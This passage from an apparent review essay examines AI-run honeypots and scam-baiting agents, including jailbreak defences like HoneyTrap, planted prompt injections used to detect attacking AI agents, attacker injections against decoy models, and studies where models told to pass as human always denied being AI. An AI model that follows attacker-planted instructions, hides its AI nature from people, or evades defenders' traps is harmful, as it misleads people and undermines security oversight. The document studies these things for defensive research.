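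Most of the traffic was as crude as Bridges and colleagues would predict. Nearly 80% of requests were only for the server's software version or list of models. Of the requests to the main text-generating function, about 60% were simple sums, probably sent to check that a model was working.

Some of the other visitors tried to read stored passwords and keys, or to install software that mines cryptocurrency. Others tried to create altered models under the names of official ones, and some planted instructions that would make a model ask its users for bitcoin. A few tried to get the server to use tools, such as reading and writing files, as if it were an agent. Organisations that run their own models can check their servers against this list. Elzer and colleagues compiled it without using a model to write any replies, which supports the view that simple decoys are enough for simple attackers.

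Security companies have meanwhile adopted the idea that decoys should target AI agents. Cisco Talos' *AI-powered honeypots*, an April 2026 post by the networking company's threat research group, demonstrates a decoy that can imitate a Linux server or a smart fridge after a change to a few lines of instructions. According to the post, the decoy would not fool a skilled person for long, so it is meant for AI agents, which favor speed over stealth. The demonstration shows that such decoys are easy to build, but it uses GPT-3.5, a model several years old, with no filter and no stored answers, and the post includes no results from real attackers to show that the decoys work.

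Talos has learned more about attackers' use of AI from another source, the logs of AI tools on hackers' own machines. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacker, probably of modest skill, who used an AI tool to turn public information about a software flaw into an automated attack. The hacker scanned 9,180 machines and took passwords and source code from 54. Cisco's Nick Biasini told Axios that companies should build honeypots to trap hackers' agents.

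This case also complicates that advice. The AI helped build the attack, but most of the 9,180 machines may have received only an ordinary automated scan. A decoy among them might have recorded nothing that required a language model. Attacking agents exist, but *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a honeypot project set up to find them, concluded that their use was at a very early stage.

Bridges and colleagues were probably right about where model-run decoys could be most useful. But the good results against AI agents so far come from laboratory tests, and decoys in the field have mostly met bots. Few skilled human intruders appear in either setting, so what Bridges and colleagues claimed about experts remains largely untested.

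### A chat service that plays along

Some researchers have put the decoy inside a service that real people use. In *HoneyTrap* (2026), Li, Lin and colleagues propose a defence for chatbots against jailbreaking, which means talking a model into breaking its own rules. Attackers often do this over several messages, beginning with innocent questions. HoneyTrap gives them replies that seem helpful but contain nothing they can use, whereas an ordinary defence would refuse to answer.

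One decoy system divides the work among four agents. The first delays its answers and keeps them vague. The second writes misleading replies that suggest the attacker is making progress. The third records the attacker's methods, and the fourth coordinates the others and strengthens the deception as evidence of an attack grows.

Li and colleagues tested it on 100 scripted attacks of three to ten messages each, with four older models. A judge model scored every reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful). They used three measures:

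- The attack success rate is the share of conversations with at least one reply scored 4 or 5.
- The mislead success rate is the share with at least one reply scored exactly 2, which they treat as a misleading answer.
- Attack resource consumption is the average number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a conversation costs the attacker.

With HoneyTrap, attacks succeeded in 6% to 14% of conversations, depending on the model, and 53% to 67% of conversations contained a misleading reply. The second figure includes conversations whether or not anyone believed the misleading reply. A conversation with both a misleading reply and a harmful one counts as a success for both the attacker and the defence.

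The paper's headline result is that HoneyTrap reduced successful attacks by 69% on average, but the comparison with ordinary defences is less impressive. Adding up the paper's results for each type of attack gives 6 successes in 100 against GPT-4 with HoneyTrap and 8 with the best alternative, which tells the model to put safety before helpfulness. HoneyTrap did much better on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 10 successful attacks compared with 25. But when human reviewers scored the replies, attacks succeeded 6% of the time with HoneyTrap and 5% with a simple reminder to behave responsibly. If a reminder blocks attacks about as well, the main benefit of adding deception is that it wastes the attacker's effort.

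When HoneyTrap mistakes an innocent user for an attacker, it gives them a deliberately useless answer that looks helpful. They may spend an hour on it or act on it, and they have no reason to complain because they don't know that anything went wrong. If the system had refused instead, they would at least have known what had happened and could have rephrased the question or looked elsewhere.

The system could mistake an innocent user for an attacker. In one example, its estimate of the probability that the user is malicious rises from 0.09 to 0.34 to 0.55 over three messages. The third message asks whether we should learn from historical leaders whose impairments affected their decisions. It comes from a scripted attack, but a history student could ask the same thing. Li and colleagues also describe a request for an article about a politician's substance abuse as harmless, although their main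 example of an attack ends with a request for a defamatory article on that subject.

HoneyTrap's replies in 100 harmless conversations scored between 7.1 and 8.4 out of 10 for quality. But the conversations came from standard sets of writing, maths and coding tasks, which hardly anyone would mistake for an attack. The paper gives no scores for the same models without HoneyTrap, and it doesn't report how often the system deceived innocent users. A fairer test would use honest questions on sensitive subjects, such as nurses' questions about overdoses or journalists' questions about extremists.

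Even a low error rate could lead a system to deceive many innocent people, because nearly everyone who uses a chat service is honest. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is an attack and the system mistakes 1% of the others for attacks. In a million conversations, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would deceive users in almost 10,000 harmless conversations. A conventional honeypot mostly avoids this problem because it has no legitimate users.

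## How well can a defender tell who is on the other end?

Decoys attract three kinds of attacker: scripted bots, AI agents and people. A scripted bot runs a fixed program, and the decoy's answers have little effect on what it does next. An AI agent reads each answer and decides what to try next. A person does that too, but more slowly, and may get bored, frustrated or angry.

Simple bots, AI agents and people each call for a different response. A simple bot does the same thing whatever the defender writes, so a stored answer and a line in the log are enough. An AI agent is worth keeping busy, because every reply costs its operator money and may send it in the wrong direction. The defender has to act quickly, though. In 951 test attacks run by Tracebit (2026), AI agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator rights in a cloud account. A person can be the most informative visitor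 but is also the riskiest to misjudge, because people hold grudges and sometimes turn out to be innocent.

The kinds also mix. A person may run a script that an AI wrote, or paste an AI's sentences into a chat.

### Planted text and reply speed

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes a honeypot that Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, built to pick out AI agents from ordinary attack traffic. They added text addressed to language models to Cowrie, a conventional honeypot, in places where an intruder would come across it. The text was a request for some small action that made no sense as part of an attack. A scripted bot can't understand such a request, so a visitor who complies has probably read it.

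That visitor could still be a person playing along, so the honeypot also measures how fast the reply comes. In the laboratory, agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read and type. Speed alone isn't enough, because most bots are just as fast. Reworr and Volkov expected the two tests together to sort visitors like this:

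| Visitor | Acts on the planted text | Replies within about 1.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | No | Usually |
| AI agent | Yes | Yes |
| Person | Possibly | No |

The honeypot ran for about three months on ten internet addresses in various countries. By January 2025 it had recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible AI agents, or about one per million.

Eight detections are very few to draw conclusions from. Even if all eight were AI agents, the long-run average for a period of the same length could be anywhere from about 3 to 16. False alarms are a bigger worry, because a test that wrongly flagged one interaction in a million would produce eight detections with no AI agents present. At least one of the eight was probably a person, since that visitor followed the planted text but often took more than ten seconds between commands.

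The count could also be much too low. An agent that ignored the planted text would look like an ordinary bot, so the honeypot could not count it. The honeypot also covered only remote login servers open to the whole internet, so an agent sent to attack a particular company would probably never have visited.

### Newer agents

Both tests are now dated. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried a similar planted message on agents running five recent models and asked each agent to identify its model. No agent correctly named its model in 30 runs. But the agents responded to the message 27 times with blank or invented answers, which still revealed that a language model was reading it.

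However, the message also exposed the decoy. Every agent recognised it as a prompt injection during the attack. The researchers looked more closely at 21 runs, excluding those in which the name of a lab computer had already hinted at a trap. In 12 of the 21, the agent went on to call the system a honeypot or a trap. The agents kept attacking, but they told their operators what they had found. A defender who plants such a message may confirm that the visitor is an AI but reveal the decoy.

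Reply speed is also a less reliable clue than it was. In one run that Pasquini and colleagues logged, an agent using the model Kimi K3 mostly took between three and nine seconds per request, which is slow enough to be a person by the 1.7-second standard. But many of those requests contained a newly written paragraph, which nobody could compose in five seconds. How much a visitor writes in a given time may be a better clue than the time alone.

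Pasquini and colleagues mainly wanted to know which AI was attacking. Their decoy services asked for a model name or some routine text as an ordinary part of the task. On the two services that collected both a name and text, they identified the right model out of 15 candidates in 90% to 92% of runs, mostly because agents gave their real model names. From writing style alone, they identified the right model 45% to 54% of the time, far better than the one in 15 expected from guessing.

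The researchers then told agents on six models to give a false name, and the agents did so in 92% of runs. The stated name now identified the model correctly only 8% of the time, down from 95%, but writing style still identified it in 77% of runs. That is a good identification rate against a disguised attacker, although the test used a single task and the researchers already had samples of each model's writing.

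Every visitor in these experiments was an AI agent, so the results don't establish that writing style can distinguish an AI from a person or a script, which a defender usually needs to do first. A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attacks by AI agents, including one by an agent running on a model the researchers hadn't prepared for, but the researchers describe such findings as sparse.

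### How people react to decoys

A defender might also learn something from how a visitor reacts to deception. The most thorough evidence on people comes from the Tularosa Study, which recruited professional red-teamers, whom organisations pay to attack their own networks. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results for 123 of them.

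Each participant spent a day attacking a private copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. About half the participants also had 50 decoys on their network, which answered scans much as real machines would, but every attempt to break into them failed. The researchers told some participants that there might be deception on the network, whether or not there was any. For each group, the table gives the average number of successful exploits (uses of a software flaw) reported and the average number of alerts for one well-known exploit aimed at real machines.

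| Decoys on the network | Told of possible deception | People | Successful exploits reported | Alerts for the well-known exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No | Yes | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Yes | No | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Decoys clearly hindered participants, and did so most when participants had also been warned that there might be deception. The warning alone had no statistically significant effect, though some people who received it without any decoys still blamed deception for their difficulties.

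Only one participant correctly identified any of the decoys. That person also mistook several real machines for decoys and said, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

People who faced decoys without being warned about them got nearly three times as many failure messages from the well-known exploit as any other group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias: the participants assumed the machines were real, so they blamed their tools and tried again. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the explanation came after the fact, but it suggests that a visitor who repeats a failing command could be a person rather than a script. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, runs a programme called ReSCIND that aims to use such biases against attackers.

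The participants had only a day and faced no punishment if caught. A criminal who has weeks and risks prison might be more careful.

### What carries over to AI

*Honeyquest for LLMs*, by Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3, gave AI models a test originally designed for people. Each of 21 models was shown 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and web server logs, and marked which lines it would attack and which looked like traps. The study collected 10,962 answers, or three per model for each snapshot, and compared them with those of 47 human red-teamers from an earlier study.

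According to the company's summary, *Hacking the Hackers*, the models chose to attack traps 78.5% of the time, while people did so 37% of the time. The models were also better at finding real weaknesses, with 77.6% correct compared with 44% for people, so they weren't just bad at the task. When a model's written reasoning identified a trap, the model attacked it anyway 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps in 98% of its reasoning and Llama 4 Maverick in 10%, but they fell for traps at similar rates, 73% and 68%.

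Decoys also drew people's attention away from real weaknesses, reducing attacks on those weaknesses by 22%. They had no statistically significant effect of this kind on the models, which marked both the decoy and the real weakness.

These results probably exaggerate how different AI attackers are. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that each model answered in a single turn, without memory or tools. The models faced no penalty for marking an extra line. In a live attack, an agent that pursues a decoy loses time and may set off an alarm, so it might choose differently.

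In live tests, a fake document diverted attacking agents from real targets. One of the traps in Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) was a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. Agents on four models reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report, but in only 2 of 40 with it. With the report in place, some agents stopped early without touching targets they could have exploited. The agents had limited time and had to choose which leads to follow, so a document they believed could steer them away from the real ones.

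Warnings seem to affect AI agents too. Tracebit found that telling an agent it might be facing deception made it significantly less likely to do the worst damage. It adds that defenders can't use this directly, because they don't write the attacker's instructions. They might get around this by putting a warning where the agent will read it, as the fake report did. Both results are Tracebit's own, and neither has been tested on a wide range of networks.

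An AI's susceptibility can also depend on its instructions. Pasquini and colleagues cite an AI hacking tool that identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions included clues about them, and 19% without the clues. Model makers could presumably train models to recognize the same clues, so a rate measured this year may not hold for later models.

Decoys are most dependable as alarms, which work even when the defender doesn't know who set them off. Every Tularosa participant who had decoys on the network triggered one before reporting a successful break-in. In 95.9% of Tracebit's 951 attacks by AI agents, decoys gave a warning before the attack succeeded, with a median lead of eight minutes.

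### Who writes the scammer's messages?

Scams pose a different problem because a person and an AI may both be writing one side of the conversation. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia that run long romance and investment scams. Most were low-level workers, many of them victims of trafficking. In the 34 interviews that covered AI, from late 2024 onward, every insider reported using ChatGPT daily. They used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies from the chat history.

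The scams could become much more automated. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust, mostly by sending scripted text messages. Gressel and colleagues consider this work easy to automate. But the figure comes from a single operation and describes work AI might take over, not work it already does. Insiders had heard of AI handling the first contact, but nobody reported a fully automated scam. They said trafficked workers were still cheaper.

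To test whether an AI could do a scammer's job, the researchers had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, one human and one an AI agent. The volunteers believed both were people. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of volunteers and the human partners with 18%, or about ten people against four. This is decent evidence that an AI can win someone's trust over a week. It is weak evidence that an AI does so better than a professional scammer, because the human partners were university staff with six hours' training and the two partners recommended different apps.

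The study also illustrates how hard the AI was to spot. Some volunteers grew suspicious during the week, but nearly all of them talked themselves out of it. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It may also be easier to choose between two partners than to judge a single stranger, as a defender must.

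Asking directly doesn't help a defender tell whether the other party is an AI. Researchers instructed three commercial models to pass as human, then asked each model five questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times each. The models denied being an AI every time.

A defending agent may be exchanging messages with another language model while a person copies and pastes between them. The writing would look like an AI's but arrive with a person's timing, so tests used on intruders could give contradictory answers. The person may also change partway through, because a senior specialist takes over to get the money once a worker has won the victim's trust. A defender who has built a profile from weeks of friendly conversation may therefore know little about the person who finally names the account for the payment.

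Reply times may still help a defender decide which conversations to pursue. Siadati and colleagues found that email scammers who replied quickly disclosed an account more often. But this finding comes from an analysis of silences whose counts don't match the rest of their study, so it is a weak basis for dropping scammers who reply slowly.

### When the guess is wrong

An innocent person's text to a wrong number looks exactly like a common opening in these scams, in which the scammer pretends to have the wrong number, apologises and starts chatting. The defender can't quickly tell from the conversation that follows either, because most of the scammers CHATTERBOX chatted with were warm and in no hurry, as an honest person looking for a friend would be.

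Automatic filters have the same difficulty. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 romance scam conversations that ended before any request for money, and ran them through moderation tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The tools flagged some of them, but always for the wrong reason, for example flagging a friendly joke as harassment.

A defender that mistakes an innocent person for an attacker hurts that person. One volunteer in the week-long experiment said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." That volunteer had agreed to take part in a study and got an explanation at the end, whereas a stranger who texted the wrong number would have agreed to nothing and would get no explanation.

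Decoy servers get a few innocent visitors. Researchers and search engines scan the internet to find out what is connected to it, and their first requests can be identical to an attacker's. Most requests to the decoys in *OllamaDrama* were routine queries of this sort, which reveal almost nothing about the sender's intentions. Logging such a request does no harm, but reporting the sender as a criminal, or sending back something intended to disable an AI attacker, could harm someone doing legitimate work.

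Attackers can also pretend. An AI agent can give a false name, as most did when Pasquini and colleagues told them to, and a person can answer planted text for fun. A scammer who has seen through a persona could play along and name an account that belongs to a rival or to someone uninvolved in the scam. If the defender's only evidence is that the attacker seemed convinced, a bank could freeze the wrong person's money.

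## What can the agent give away?

Attackers can study the agent too. It answers almost anything they send, and some answers may reveal things the defender wanted to keep private. This may happen because of a prompt injection, an overly helpful answer to an ordinary question, or a mistake by the model.

The most serious leak is personal data about real people. If an agent takes over a conversation a scammer began with a bank customer, the conversation history may already contain the customer's name, town and account number, and the agent may repeat them. The customer could then lose money or receive threats.

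An agent can also disclose facts about the defender's systems. A company that wants a convincing decoy server might describe its real network to the model, and the model's replies could then reveal a real machine to an intruder. This would hurt the company and anyone whose data it holds. Vero and colleagues avoided the problem in Honeyval by giving their decoys no access to real systems and no information that the attackers didn't also have.

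The agent could also leak its instructions or what the defender already knows. If it reveals that banks have flagged a mule account, the scammer will switch to a new one, and the next victim's payment will go through.

Finally, the agent may reveal that it is a decoy. If it does, the operator loses the engagement, and the scammer can go back to looking for real victims.

### Scoring each reply for risk

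*AI-in-the-Loop* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can't avoid handling real personal data, because it replies on behalf of a real person. It monitors a user's messages and estimates how likely the other party is to be a scammer. When the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system warns the user and, if the user agrees, takes over the replies.

For each message from the scammer, the model writes five candidate replies. The system gives each one an engagement score, E, for how likely the scammer is to keep talking, and a harm score, H, for the risk that the reply discloses personal data or otherwise endangers the user. Both run from 0 to 1. The system discards any candidate with a harm score above 0.4. From the rest, it sends the one with the highest value of f, the reply's overall usefulness:

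f = α · log(1 + E) − γ · H²

The weight α sets how much engagement counts, and γ sets how much harm counts. The logarithm makes each further gain in engagement add a little less, and the square makes the penalty grow faster as harm rises.

Hossain and colleagues illustrate the formula with four replies, using α = 1 and γ = 5. But in their experiments they used α = 2 and γ = 1, which makes harm count a tenth as much relative to engagement. The table gives the scores under both settings, using natural logarithms.

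| Reply | E | H | f in the illustration | f with the experiments' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the scammer to explain again | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| Offers to resend part of a bank account number | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.61 | 1.03 |
| Says only that it isn't sure | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Gives a full social security number | 0.2 | 0.8 | −3.02 | −0.28 |

In the illustration, the formula itself rules out the offer to resend bank details. But with the experiments' weights, that offer scores far higher than the safe but dull reply, and only the 0.4 cut-off stops the system from sending it. Squaring a harm score below 1 also makes it smaller, so a reply right at the cut-off loses only 0.16. Most of the protection therefore comes from the cut-off, which works only if the model scores harm correctly.

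The system also judges each reply separately. A first name, an employer and a neighbourhood, sent in three different messages, might each look harmless but together identify the user.

### How much did it leak?

The paper's main figures are an engagement score of about 0.80 and a personal data leakage score of no more than 0.0085. The leakage score is a risk rating that a model assigned on a scale from 0 to 1, so it doesn't mean that fewer than 1% of replies leaked something. Both figures come from a simulation in which ten users' devices trained a shared model over 30 rounds. Each device sent back changes to the model and kept its conversations private, an approach called federated learning. The conversations were a mixture of AI-written dialogues and archived exchanges between scammers and baiters, so no live scammer was trying to get anything out of the agent.

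Another test produced much worse figures. Hossain and colleagues replayed archived scambaiting conversations of more than ten turns and had four guard models write the baiter's side. Developers train guard models to judge whether text is safe, and the team had trained these four further to write replies.

| Model | Turns within the safety limit | Average engagement | Average personal data risk |
|---|---|---|---|
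| LlamaGuard | 7 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| MD-Judge | 9 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

Even the lowest of these risk scores is 20 times the headline figure. Two are above 0.4, which would be impossible if the scores covered only replies that passed the cut-off. The scores may include replies the system would have discarded, in which case they overstate what a scammer would have seen.

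Hossain and colleagues conclude that stricter guard models expose less personal data but make conversations shorter and less rich. The original LlamaGuard fits this pattern, with the lowest risk, the lowest engagement and the shortest conversations, though these were only two turns shorter than those of the longest-running models. LlamaGuard 3 had less than half the risk of LlamaGuard 2 and nearly the same engagement, so an operator may be able to reduce leaks without losing much engagement. The models may also differ in ways other than strictness.

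Three human reviewers read replies from 100 archived conversations and judged 96% of MD-Judge's replies safe, compared with 92% of LlamaGuard 3's. Even at 96%, a conversation with 20 replies has a 56% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply, if the errors are independent.

### Identities that belong to nobody

Keeping real personal data out of the model's input is a more dependable way to keep it out of the replies. Spokoyny and colleagues did this in CHATTERBOX, whose agent speaks only as invented people. They gave the personas common names and placed them in large American cities, so that a scammer who searched for one would be unlikely to single out a real person.

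The personas also need faces because scammers ask for photographs. The team started with real selfies and used an image model to replace each face with a synthetic one. A person then checked that the new faces didn't resemble real people, although they couldn't check against everyone. The original backgrounds stayed in the pictures, so they may still show the real person's home.

The agent never volunteers a phone number. When a scammer wants to move to WhatsApp, the agent asks for the scammer's number and sends the first message. This prevents the model from making up a number, which could belong to a stranger. The scammer sees a number when the message arrives, but it belongs to one of eight accounts the researchers set up for the project.

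Personas with the same first name share a WhatsApp account, which saves money but creates another way to expose the decoy. A scammer chatting with two of them could discover that they have the same phone number. The system therefore stops a conversation from moving to WhatsApp if the scammer is already talking to another persona on that account, but two scammers could still discover the shared number by comparing the numbers they were given.

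The researchers also stripped their transcripts of the contact details of everyone who had written to the personas. This protects any innocent person who got through the screening.

### Slips and tests

An agent with an invented identity has to keep its story consistent. The models in CHATTERBOX wrote both sides of a conversation, added safety commentary, got the time of day wrong and tried to send selfies on apps where the software couldn't send any. Models from the LLaMA 3 family sometimes produced nothing but streams of emoticons.

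Some of these mistakes reveal much more than others. A tired person might say good morning at the wrong hour, but would not accidentally write both sides of a conversation. Safety commentary may be even worse, because it can show the scammer both that a machine is writing and that it has flagged the conversation as suspicious.

The first models the team tried refused some of what the personas required, and their replies were long and unnatural. Some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI. At first, people chose the best of several drafts, but this became too much work as the number of conversations grew. Newer models and a fixed format for replies reduced the errors. A person who approves every message, as on Siadati and colleagues' email platform, could also catch a slip before the scammer sees it.

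Scammers also test the personas deliberately. Most conversations with CHATTERBOX included a question about whether the victim was genuine, and in 20.1% the scammer asked for a selfie. The system sent one in 9.4% of conversations, slightly less than half of those in which a scammer asked. Nearly all the unmet requests came on Truth Social or Bluesky, where the system didn't send pictures. On WhatsApp, it fulfilled 83.7% of requests. It couldn't produce audio or video, so a scammer who insisted on a video call would have got only excuses, though plenty of real people also refuse video calls with strangers.

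Asking directly whether the other party is an AI is probably a weaker test. The models that Gressel and colleagues told to pass as human always denied being an AI, though the researchers asked only what an ordinary person might ask and used no technical tricks. A defender's agent with similar instructions would probably deny it too, so its mistakes are more likely to expose it than a direct question.

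Knowing too much can also be a problem. The agent passed the "alaye" test because it didn't know the word, and a model that explained it correctly would have failed.

### How attackers recognise a fake computer

Decoy computers have similar weaknesses. Bridges and colleagues group the ways to fingerprint them into four classes, which have persisted though the specific tricks have changed.

| Class | What exposes the decoy | What a model can hide | What a model can't hide |
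|---|---|---|---|
| Contents and network posture | Default files, or services that don't belong together | It can write varied, plausible files and greetings | Open ports and low-level network traits |
| Outputs and behaviour | Wrong answers or odd timing | It can fit each answer to earlier commands | Delays, and displays that should keep updating |
| Functional limits | Actions that appear to succeed but have no effect | It can print a convincing success message | The missing file, program or network traffic |
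| Combined features | Many weak clues that software weighs together | Its varied answers defeat fixed signatures | Clues from the other three classes, which still add up |

A model supplies only text, so it can't fix faults anywhere else. Limits on what a decoy can do are the hardest to remove safely, so operators restrict its outgoing traffic even when it is a real machine. Bridges and colleagues cite research in which this restriction exposed the decoy, because an ordinary machine would have let the traffic through. A persona has the same kind of limit, since it can talk about installing a trading app but can't install one.

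Attackers can also have a language model look for the clues. Bridges and colleagues describe Beekeeper, a tool that uses a model to find what is unrealistic about a honeypot so that defenders can improve it. An attacker could use a model in the same way.

Attacking models may need help recognizing decoys. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found that a hacking tool caught far more decoys when its instructions included clues. The telltale signs appeared about equally often with or without the clues, but agents that weren't given the clues mostly failed to interpret the signs as evidence of deception. Agents given the clues mistook the one genuine service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time.

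These were laboratory tests on conventional open-source decoys. Decoys run by a language model give more varied answers and might be harder to detect. Still, the result suggests that some decoys have fooled AI attackers mainly because nobody had told the attackers what to look for. Much of that information is already public.

### What does discovery cost?

Often the only harm is that the attacker leaves and the defender learns nothing more. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) describes an attacking AI agent with a limited budget that considers which machines might be honeypots when it chooses its targets. Such caution can help the defender a little, because having to check every machine slows the attacker down. But once attackers know how to recognise a common honeypot, they can avoid every copy that its operators haven't changed.

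A scammer who stops replying may have discovered the agent or may have found a more promising victim. This silence is as hard to interpret as a short session on a decoy server, so an operator can't easily count how often attackers discover the agent.

False information can do more harm, because the defender may act on it. In the laboratory, Cordeiro and colleagues altered the information that one decoy reported while the decoy kept running normally. A scammer who names an innocent person's bank account also gives the defender false information, and in both cases the engagement looks successful.

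An attacker may also retaliate. Cordeiro and colleagues disabled another decoy without leaving a trace in its log, and basic checks still showed it as running. A company that relied on such a decoy as an alarm would see an empty log and conclude that nobody had broken in. The researchers reported the flaws they found to the decoys' developers.

A scammer who wants revenge on a CHATTERBOX persona has no real person to find. In a system like Hossain and colleagues', the agent takes over a scammer's conversation with a real user, so the scammer already knows that user's account and perhaps their name. If the scammer realises that an agent took over, they can retaliate against the user even if the agent leaked nothing.

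## How can an attacker turn the agent to their own use?

An attacker who realizes they are talking to an AI agent may try to use it for their own purposes, and the agent's job makes this easier than it would be with most chatbots. A shop loses very little by refusing a strange request to its chatbot or blocking the customer who sent it. But a defending agent is there to receive strange requests, and each refusal may end the conversation. Strict filtering has the same drawback, because the messages a filter would block are often the ones the operator most wants to see.

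The attacker's text can also stay in the model's input long after it was sent. The software sends the earlier conversation along with each new message, so something the attacker wrote on Monday may reach the model again on Friday. The decoy server in Guan, Cao and Zhu's *HoneyLLM* prompts the model to assess whether each command could affect later ones. If it could, the software stores the command and the reply and includes both in later inputs. This keeps the simulated machine consistent, but it also preserves anything else the attacker put in the command.

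### Instructions in the attacker's messages

Guan and colleagues warn that an attacker could put instructions to the model inside a command and get the decoy to misbehave, admit that it is a decoy or name the model behind it. They left defences against this to future work. Bridges and colleagues found two other papers on decoy servers that identify the same weakness. None of these warnings describes a real attack.

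A 2024 demonstration at hack.lu, a security conference, simply asked two open models in a web request whether they were honeypots, and both answered yes. The obvious remedy is to instruct the model never to admit it. Malhotra did this in LLMHoney but conceded that attackers might still try prompt injection. *SBASH* (Adebimpe, Neukirchen and Welsh, 2025), a design for decoy servers that run on small local models, claims that a malicious message cannot override such instructions, but its tests covered accuracy, speed and realism. The claim is too strong, because a model can't reliably tell its operator's instructions from an attacker's.

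SBASH also compares each input with a list of standard commands before the model sees it. A visitor who types a question instead of a command gets the usual "command not found" error. This check takes little computation and should stop plain questions, but a permitted command can still carry other text, which is what worries Guan and colleagues. The list also stops the model from answering commands that no programmer foresaw, which was part of the reason for using a model. An intruder who tries an unusual tool gets an error and may well leave.

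LIMBOSH, a decoy Linux server that Johnson and colleagues described in 2024, checks both the attacker's input and the model's reply. It first alters the input and marks where it begins and ends, so that the main language model is less likely to mistake it for instructions. A separate classifier then judges whether the input looks like an injection. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision rules, so an attacker can't persuade it as they might persuade a language model. Finally, a second language model, working in a separate context, checks the reply. This model may never receive an instruction that misled the main one, unless the reply contains it.

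In a test of realism, four security professionals attacked both LIMBOSH and a real server without knowing that either might be a honeypot, and three of them believed LIMBOSH was real. Neither Bridges and colleagues nor Adebimpe and colleagues report how many injections the checks stop or how many harmless commands they block by mistake. An operator would need both figures, since a wrongly blocked command may look to the intruder like a fault in the decoy.

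Attackers have sent injections to deployed decoys. Elzer and colleagues recorded some during the 84 days of *OllamaDrama*. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, reports a message whose sender claimed to have switched off every safety rule and asked the model to confirm it. But both sets of decoys posed as ordinary AI servers, so the senders were probably trying to unlock a model for their own use, without knowing that a defender was running the server.

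The security company Sekoia ran a decoy of Flowise, a program for building AI agents, and an attacker stole the server's credentials and tried to misuse its agent. So attackers do go after agents they find inside a decoy. But this isn't evidence that a scammer or intruder has taken over an agent that was talking to them, which is what worries defenders.

Newer models may resist the cruder attempts. Attacking agents recognised instructions planted by defenders in Pasquini and colleagues' tests, and often didn't follow such instructions in Honeyval. A defender's model might resist an attacker's instructions equally well, but the attacker can keep trying new wordings for as long as the agent keeps answering.

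### Floods and bills

An attacker who can't control the agent can still overload it. Each reply takes computing power, and an operator who rents a model pays for every one. The attacker can send so many messages that the service stops answering, or keep it answering until the operator's bill becomes a problem. Security researchers call the second attack "denial of wallet".

Honeypots face the first problem even when nobody intends it. Guan and colleagues compared their decoys' use of three commercial models over two hours on 27 May 2024 with the providers' limits for entry-level customers. The limit was 60,000 tokens a minute for GPT-3.5 and 30,000 for GPT-4o. The sessions that reached the models stayed well below the limits, but the scans that the filter had diverted to Cowrie would have exceeded them.

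This is good evidence that a small operator can't connect a decoy directly to a rented model and expect it to keep working. Bridges and colleagues describe it as proof that ordinary attack traffic already overloads such decoys, but the diverted scans never reached a model, so Guan and colleagues had to estimate how many tokens the scans would have used. The estimate covers only one two-hour period at the lowest level of service.

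A program with stored answers could handle most of this traffic without a model. Lenhard's company, Vectoral, launched 14 decoy AI servers in late October 2026, and in four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, or about 1,100 requests a day for each decoy. Roughly three quarters of the requests were inventory checks, such as requests for a list of models, and only about 6% of the addresses asked a model to generate anything.

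In addition to its filter, HoneyLLM lets only one attack session use the model at a time and sends all others to Cowrie, a conventional decoy. This caps the cost, but an interesting intruder who arrives while the model is busy gets Cowrie instead.

Without a cap, costs can rise quickly. According to Adebimpe and colleagues, an early model-run decoy cost $0.40 per half hour of active use. At that price, one visitor active around the clock would cost about $19 a day, and a hundred at once would cost about $1,900. The provider's rate limit might keep the bill below that, but only by cutting off the decoy. A local model avoids the provider's charges and limits, but a flood of requests can still overload the machine it runs on.

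In Honeyval, the attacker usually paid more than the defender, but those attackers ran a language model for every request. A script that floods the agent with the same message costs almost nothing to run, so an operator can learn little from Honeyval's results about the relative cost of a flood. Elzer and colleagues recorded attempts to exhaust their decoys' resources, but these were harmless because the decoys didn't run a model.

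### A honeypot with customers

Many people who look for AI servers would rather use them than disable them. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) repeatedly found that question in honeypot logs and concluded that the senders were looking for open models to use, not necessarily to exploit.

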